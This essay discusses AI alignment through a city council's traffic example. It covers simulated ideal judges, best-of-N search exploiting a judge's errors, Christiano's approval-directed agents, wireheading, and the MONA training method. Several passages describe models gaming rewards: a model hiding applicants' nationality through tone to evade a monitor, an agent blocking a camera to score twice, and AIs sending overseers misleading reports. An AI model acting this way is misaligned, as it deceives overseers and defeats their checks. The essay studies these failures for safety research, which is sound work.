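Suppose ordinary messages move Christiano's confidence in X up or down at random, typically by 0.2 percentage points. Over 100 messages, the changes mostly cancel out, leaving a typical shift of about two points. An attacker who writes ten such messages for each one sent, and sends the one most favourable to X, will raise his confidence by about 31 points over the same 100 messages.

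A defender could notice this trend after about ten messages, but a series of good arguments for X would also produce one. The attacker knows what the nine unsent messages said, while the defender sees only the one that arrived. Christiano accepted that this could be a problem when the right conclusion depends on information that other people have and his AI lacks. The sceptic thought the problem was more general, because nobody yet knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

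Christiano's broader answer was to postpone difficult moral questions until after a dangerous period of rapid technological change. In the meantime, an AI could decline to treat messages from untrusted people as evidence about what is good. He worried that people would keep arguing online anyway. The two did not settle whether communities could recover their trust in one another afterwards.

A developer has more control over a simulated judge and can have it reflect on a fixed set of material that no attacker has touched. This would keep out the marketer, but also any good argument the developer had not thought to include.

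### What a simulator should report when judges disagree

Suppose the council's model simulates 100 ideal judges, and 70 would lower the speed limit while 30 would keep it. The model could output the majority's verdict, the split, or no answer.

If the model outputs only "lower the limit", the council won't learn that the judges disagreed. "70%" is also ambiguous. It could mean that 70% of the simulated judges would lower the limit, or that the model simulated one judge and is 70% confident about her verdict. Better predictions could reduce the model's uncertainty about one judge, but not a real disagreement between judges whose verdicts it already predicts perfectly.

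The split also depends on which judges the developer simulates. If she lets 70 judges hear about lost years first and 30 hear about drivers' choices first, she will get this 70–30 split. With 50 of each, the split would be even. A percentage can therefore look like a fact about value when it mainly reflects how the developer set up the simulation.

It would be more useful to report the range of verdicts and what causes the differences:

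| Lives saved each year | What the judges say | What the model should report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All would keep the limit | Keep it |
| 2 | They disagree | Judges value a life at 60,000 or 175,000 hours of delay, depending on which argument they hear first |
| 4 | All would lower the limit | Lower it |

Checking whether the judges agree won't detect an error they all share, such as the effect of the paperclip advertisement. The model should therefore vary the conditions of reflection, as well as the order of the arguments, before giving a single verdict.

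The model should sometimes decline to give a verdict, for example because the judges' answers might change with the colour of the room, or because it may be unable to predict what anyone would conclude after reflecting for so long. It should still explain why, because the council has to do something. If the council keeps the current limit because the model gave no verdict, it in effect sides with the judges who would keep it. The council could instead try the lower limit for six months, since it can reverse that decision if a later argument changes its mind.

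The council should interpret the disagreement differently depending on which theory of value is true. If we would value either policy under ideal conditions, a theory like Lewis's may imply that neither is uniquely right. A direct translator would then have to report the same split. If robust realism is true, at least some of the judges are mistaken, and their disagreement shows that their verdicts are weak evidence.

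## What happens when plans are chosen to please a simulated overseer

So far, the council has asked its simulated judge about a speed limit that people had already proposed. It could instead have an AI generate thousands of traffic plans and carry out whichever one the judge would rate highest. The judge's ratings would then have to be much more accurate, because the search will tend to find plans that she rates too highly.

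### Answering, rating and searching

The council can ask a simulated judge a question, such as how many hours of delay a life is worth, and weigh her answer with everything else it knows. It can also ask her to rate a plan from its engineers, or let an AI search for the plan she would rate highest.

Suppose the AI writes 10,000 plans, and the judge rates each from 0 to 10. One plan deserves a 10 and gets it. Ten bad plans also get a 10 because they mislead her. One of these has ambulance crews drive victims away before treating them, so that more die in hospital, where the police don't count them. The judge rates the other 9,989 plans correctly.

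She therefore misjudges only one plan in 1,000. But if the AI picks at random from the 11 plans with a top rating, it will pick a bad one 10 times in 11. And if the good plan had scored only 9 because its description was honest about its drawbacks, the AI would never pick it.

The same judge is much more reliable about the engineers' plans. Suppose half of those plans deserve a 10, and she mistakenly gives a 10 to about one in 1,000 of the rest, the same rate as for the AI's bad plans. Then about 99.9% of the engineers' plans that she gives a 10 will deserve it.

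Making the AI consider fewer plans doesn't by itself make a top-rated plan more likely to be good. If the AI looks at three plans at random, there is about a 0.3% chance that one of them deceives the judge and only a 0.03% chance that one is the good plan, so a top-rated plan is still ten times more likely to be deceptive than good. The council is safer mainly because the AI will usually find no top-rated plan.

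### Why average accuracy doesn't settle the matter

A better judge helps, but it matters which mistakes she stops making:

| The judge's mistakes | Accuracy | Chance that the chosen plan is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a 10 to ten bad plans | 99.9% | 91% |
| Gives a 10 to one bad plan | 99.99% | 50% |
| Gives a 0 to 1,000 plans that deserve a 5 | 90% | 0% |

The judge in the last row is wrong 100 times as often as the judge in the first row, but her mistakes never affect which plan wins. A judge who is sometimes fooled by bad plans would have to be fooled by fewer than one plan in 990,000 to bring the risk below 1%.

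Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem with computer programs. They had models write many programs for each task, then ran those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests through a much more thorough set. Trying again can't make a passing program more likely to be correct, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how many tries a model gets. Weaker models' passing programs were faulty more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the researchers penalized faulty programs, the best number of tries was often below ten, and it could be zero if the penalty for a faulty program exceeded the benefit of a correct one.

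Wrongly rejecting a good plan usually does less harm than approving a bad one, because the AI can look for another. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) examines a model that checks the steps of mathematical solutions. Of the steps it approved, 89% were correct, but this figure was high only because most steps were correct. The model also approved 69% of the incorrect steps. A stricter checker approved 47% of the incorrect steps, but rejected 13% of the correct ones instead of 4%. When the researchers used the stricter checker to train a small model, its score on school maths problems rose from 31% to 43%, though its scores on two harder sets fell slightly.

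A judge's overall agreement with people can also be misleading. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Much of the correlation came from differences in how good the answers to each question tended to be, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question. GPT-5 also gave two answers the same score about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test with pairs of answers, asking it to compare them directly raised the improvement from 21% to 61%.

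Two judges can be almost equally accurate and still differ enormously in how much searching they can withstand. Suppose good plans score 60 on average and bad plans 50, and each group's scores follow a bell curve. The good plans' scores have a standard deviation of 10. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the number of candidates at which the best-scoring bad plan catches up with the best-scoring good one:

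*n* ≈ exp((60 − 50)² / (2(*s* − 10)²))

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the bad plans' scores, and it must be greater than 10. If *s* is 12, the judge prefers a random good plan to a random bad one 74% of the time, and the bad plans catch up at about 270,000 candidates. If *s* is 13, she still prefers the good plan 73% of the time, but the bad plans catch up at about 260 candidates.

In the simpler model of *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), where the judge's scores and the plans' true values follow a joint bell curve, searching through more plans always helps, though slowly. A judge who picks the better of two plans 61.5% of the time needs 907 candidates to do as well as a judge with 79.4% accuracy does with eight. The council can't tell from either judge's accuracy which model describes its situation.

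The problem also affects training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looked at groups of programs that a model wrote for the same task. In about 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one program that passed the tests, every passing program was wrong, so training favoured only faulty programs.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In 2014 Christiano proposed an AI called Arthur that chooses one action at a time. Arthur estimates the rating that a person called Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour, in contrast with goal-directed behaviour, where an AI pursues some outcome by whatever means it can find.

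Arthur's decisions are limited by both Arthur's and Hugh's abilities. If Arthur plays chess, it makes moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to be less dangerous. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do a mediocre job, whereas an AI with the wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem. Developers could also start with a simple Arthur and an ordinary Hugh, then improve both together, for example by amplification.

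Arthur's choice also depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because it takes only a few extra minutes, the detour has the higher expected rating and Arthur takes it.

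One objection is that someone has to specify what "considered it at length" means, or Arthur has to learn it, as with any idealized overseer. Arthur also needs an accurate model of Hugh as he is now. Christiano suggested a few hours of thought, which is close enough to ordinary life that Hugh's values probably wouldn't change much. A defender of the idea added that Arthur could learn to predict Hugh's ratings from examples, and that prediction errors would make Arthur less useful but not hostile.

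That seems plausible if Arthur chooses between a few simple actions. But choosing the top-rated action also means searching for the actions the predictor overrates most. If an action can be any string of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible actions. Even if the predictor overrates only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them, there are still 10²⁰⁰ overrated actions.

A perfect simulation of Hugh might not solve this. One commenter imagined showing a simulated Hugh a description of every possible course of action, and predicted that one of the descriptions would brainwash him into approving. Someone replied that Hugh should rate single actions instead of long sequences, and should be smarter than whatever process proposes them. The reply noted that a description that corrupts the simulated Hugh would not necessarily affect the real one. The real Hugh would still have to live with whatever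 action the simulation approved.

### Present judges and future judges

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) explains what approval-direction is meant to prevent. If an AI tries to maximize the output of a device that scores its performance, it has a reason to tamper with the device. Developers can remove that reason by having the AI assess its plans with the device as it is now, which gives tampering a low score. Demski calls this the easy problem of "wireheading", the term for an AI seizing control of its own reward. In the hard problem, the score comes from a person, and an AI that aims for a high future score has a reason to manipulate her. Approval-directed agents apply the same solution by using the person's present judgment to assess possible actions.

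Suppose Hugh runs the council's roads department, and doesn't know how the police count deaths. Here is how he might rate three plans:

| Plan | Hugh's rating a year later | Hugh's rating now |
|---|---|---|
| Build a safer crossing | 8 | 8 |
| Send Hugh misleading reports until he believes the road is safe | 10 | 0 |
| Have ambulance crews drive victims away before treating them, to "clear the road sooner" | 9 | 9 |

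An AI that maximizes Hugh's future rating will send him misleading reports. An AI that relies on his present rating won't, because it has no incentive to corrupt his later judgment. But it will still choose the ambulance plan, because Hugh doesn't yet understand what is wrong with it.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so a model can learn early steps that make later rewards easier to get dishonestly. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be. The overseer must make this prediction without seeing what the action leads to.

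In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The model didn't learn to do this when it was trained with the new method.

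The trick returned when approval depended on results. The researchers gave the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and scored the copy's decision, instead of asking an overseer to predict whether the application would be useful. A more knowledgeable overseer could cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine one who consults a prediction market. The traders notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, without mentioning that the model will get it by cheating. The overseer then rewards a trick she would have rejected if she had understood it. Developers who idealize an overseer therefore have to improve her understanding of how a plan works as well as her forecasts of its score.

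Under this method, a single action can still deceive the overseer, as the ambulance plan does. The method also discourages good actions whose value she can't see, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder.

Replacing the overseer with a learned model may make the second limit worse. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used a game in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking a camera. With ordinary training, the agent cheated this way 91.5% of the time. With exact approval, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval, it also never cheated but did the task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might improve the agent or bring back the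 cheating.

### Pride and imagined role models

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended approval-direction but rejected the training methods that Christiano had proposed for it. He argued from how people behave. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, so Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex wants Hugh's approval, and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad to him even if he is sure it would work.

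Byrnes thinks an innate drive in the human brain produces this feeling, and that an AI built on similar principles might have something like it. Alex might still deceive Hugh if he wanted something else badly enough. Byrnes presents pride as evidence that an intelligent mind can work this way, and says he doesn't know whether it could lead to safe AI.

Byrnes discusses two difficulties that Demski had raised. One is that the AI needs a learned stand-in for its overseer, because even a person considers millions of plans a year, too many for anyone else to check. The stand-in may come to differ from the real overseer. The same can happen to Alex, whose pride depends on what he believes about Hugh, because Hugh may care less about honesty than Alex thinks.

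The simulated overseer may also not understand the plan. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The real overseer wouldn't understand the phrase, so neither would a faithful copy of her. Developers could give the copy the AI's knowledge, but then they couldn't check this idealized overseer's verdicts against the real one's.

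A commenter objected that no feedback corrects imagined approval if it drifts from what is good. The commenter also doubted that anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy is motivated mainly by the approval of imaginary people rather than real ones. Byrnes replied that a few examples are enough to show what a brain can do, and that some people stick to their principles even when those they care about most will despise them for it. This answers the doubt about whether such people exist, but not the objection about feedback. Byrnes also thinks that this kind of pride grows out of a lifetime of real approval. Developers could similarly keep comparing the stand-in's ratings with the real overseer's, but this would only bring the stand-in closer to what she approves of, even where she is mistaken.

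A critic of approval-directed agents thinks the problem is what the AI is trying to do. In the critic's example, a mother can make her son care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. Caring about her judgment gives him a reason to look for things that would fool her, whereas if he cares about working hard, he may still make mistakes but isn't looking for them. Another researcher replied that the mother might not instil exactly the right value. Her son might come to love difficult challenges, take increasingly hard courses, and get worse and worse grades.

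Alex is more like the son who cares about hard work, because he uses the imagined Hugh to reject bad plans, not to search for the plan that would please Hugh most. An AI that used its simulated judge only to reject plans would exploit fewer of the judge's mistakes, but it would need another source of plans, and their quality would depend on that source.

### What would make a simulated verdict acceptable

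The strictest standard requires the verdict to match the truth. The council can't check every verdict, since it would then have no need for the judge, but it can check some. If it checks 100 of the 10,000 plans at random, it has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten that deceived her. If it checks a few of the 11 top-rated plans, it will find the problem almost at once. Developers should therefore test a simulated judge mainly on the plans an AI would choose, rather than on typical ones.

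A more modest standard is that the judge should do no worse than the best available human process. Suppose the council's engineers choose a bad plan one time in five. An AI that searches for the judge's favourite plan chooses badly 91% of the time, even if she is right 99.9% of the time. She could easily meet the standard if she only rated the engineers' plans. The comparison also has to include how bad the mistakes are. People's bad plans often have familiar faults that someone else can spot, while the AI's search favours bad plans whose faults the judge can't see.

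The council might tolerate many mistakes as long as none causes irreversible harm. Suppose the good plan is worth 1 unit to the city and each bad one does *c* units of harm. Picking at random from the 11 top-rated plans is worth (1 − 10*c*)/11 on average, which is positive only if *c* is less than 0.1. Harm might be that small for plans that cause a few traffic jams, but not for one that lets people die. The council could tell the AI to avoid anything irreversible, but someone would have to recognise which plans have irreversible effects, and the ambulance plan looks harmless. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that their method may be necessary when developers can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitoring to catch them all.

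Developers could also accept mistakes that people can correct later. This is part of the appeal of approval-directed agents, since Hugh can approve of Arthur asking him before doing anything unusual, and of changes to Arthur's design. But someone has to notice the mistake, still want to correct it, and be able to. Manipulation could make people stop wanting to correct it. Christiano also worried that if developers accidentally specified the wrong overseer, that overseer might approve only actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, so he would never notice the error.

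Correcting mistakes can also be slow. Suppose the council tries the 11 top-rated plans in random order for six months each. On average, it will reach the good one on the sixth trial, after two and a half years. If that plan saves two lives a year, the delay leads to five more deaths, in addition to any harm the bad plans do. Six months may also be too short to recognise the good plan. If eight people usually die on the road each year, the council would expect four deaths in a normal six months and three under the good plan, a difference that could easily be chance. Hospital records of how long victims waited for treatment would expose the ambulance plan much sooner, if someone thought to check them.
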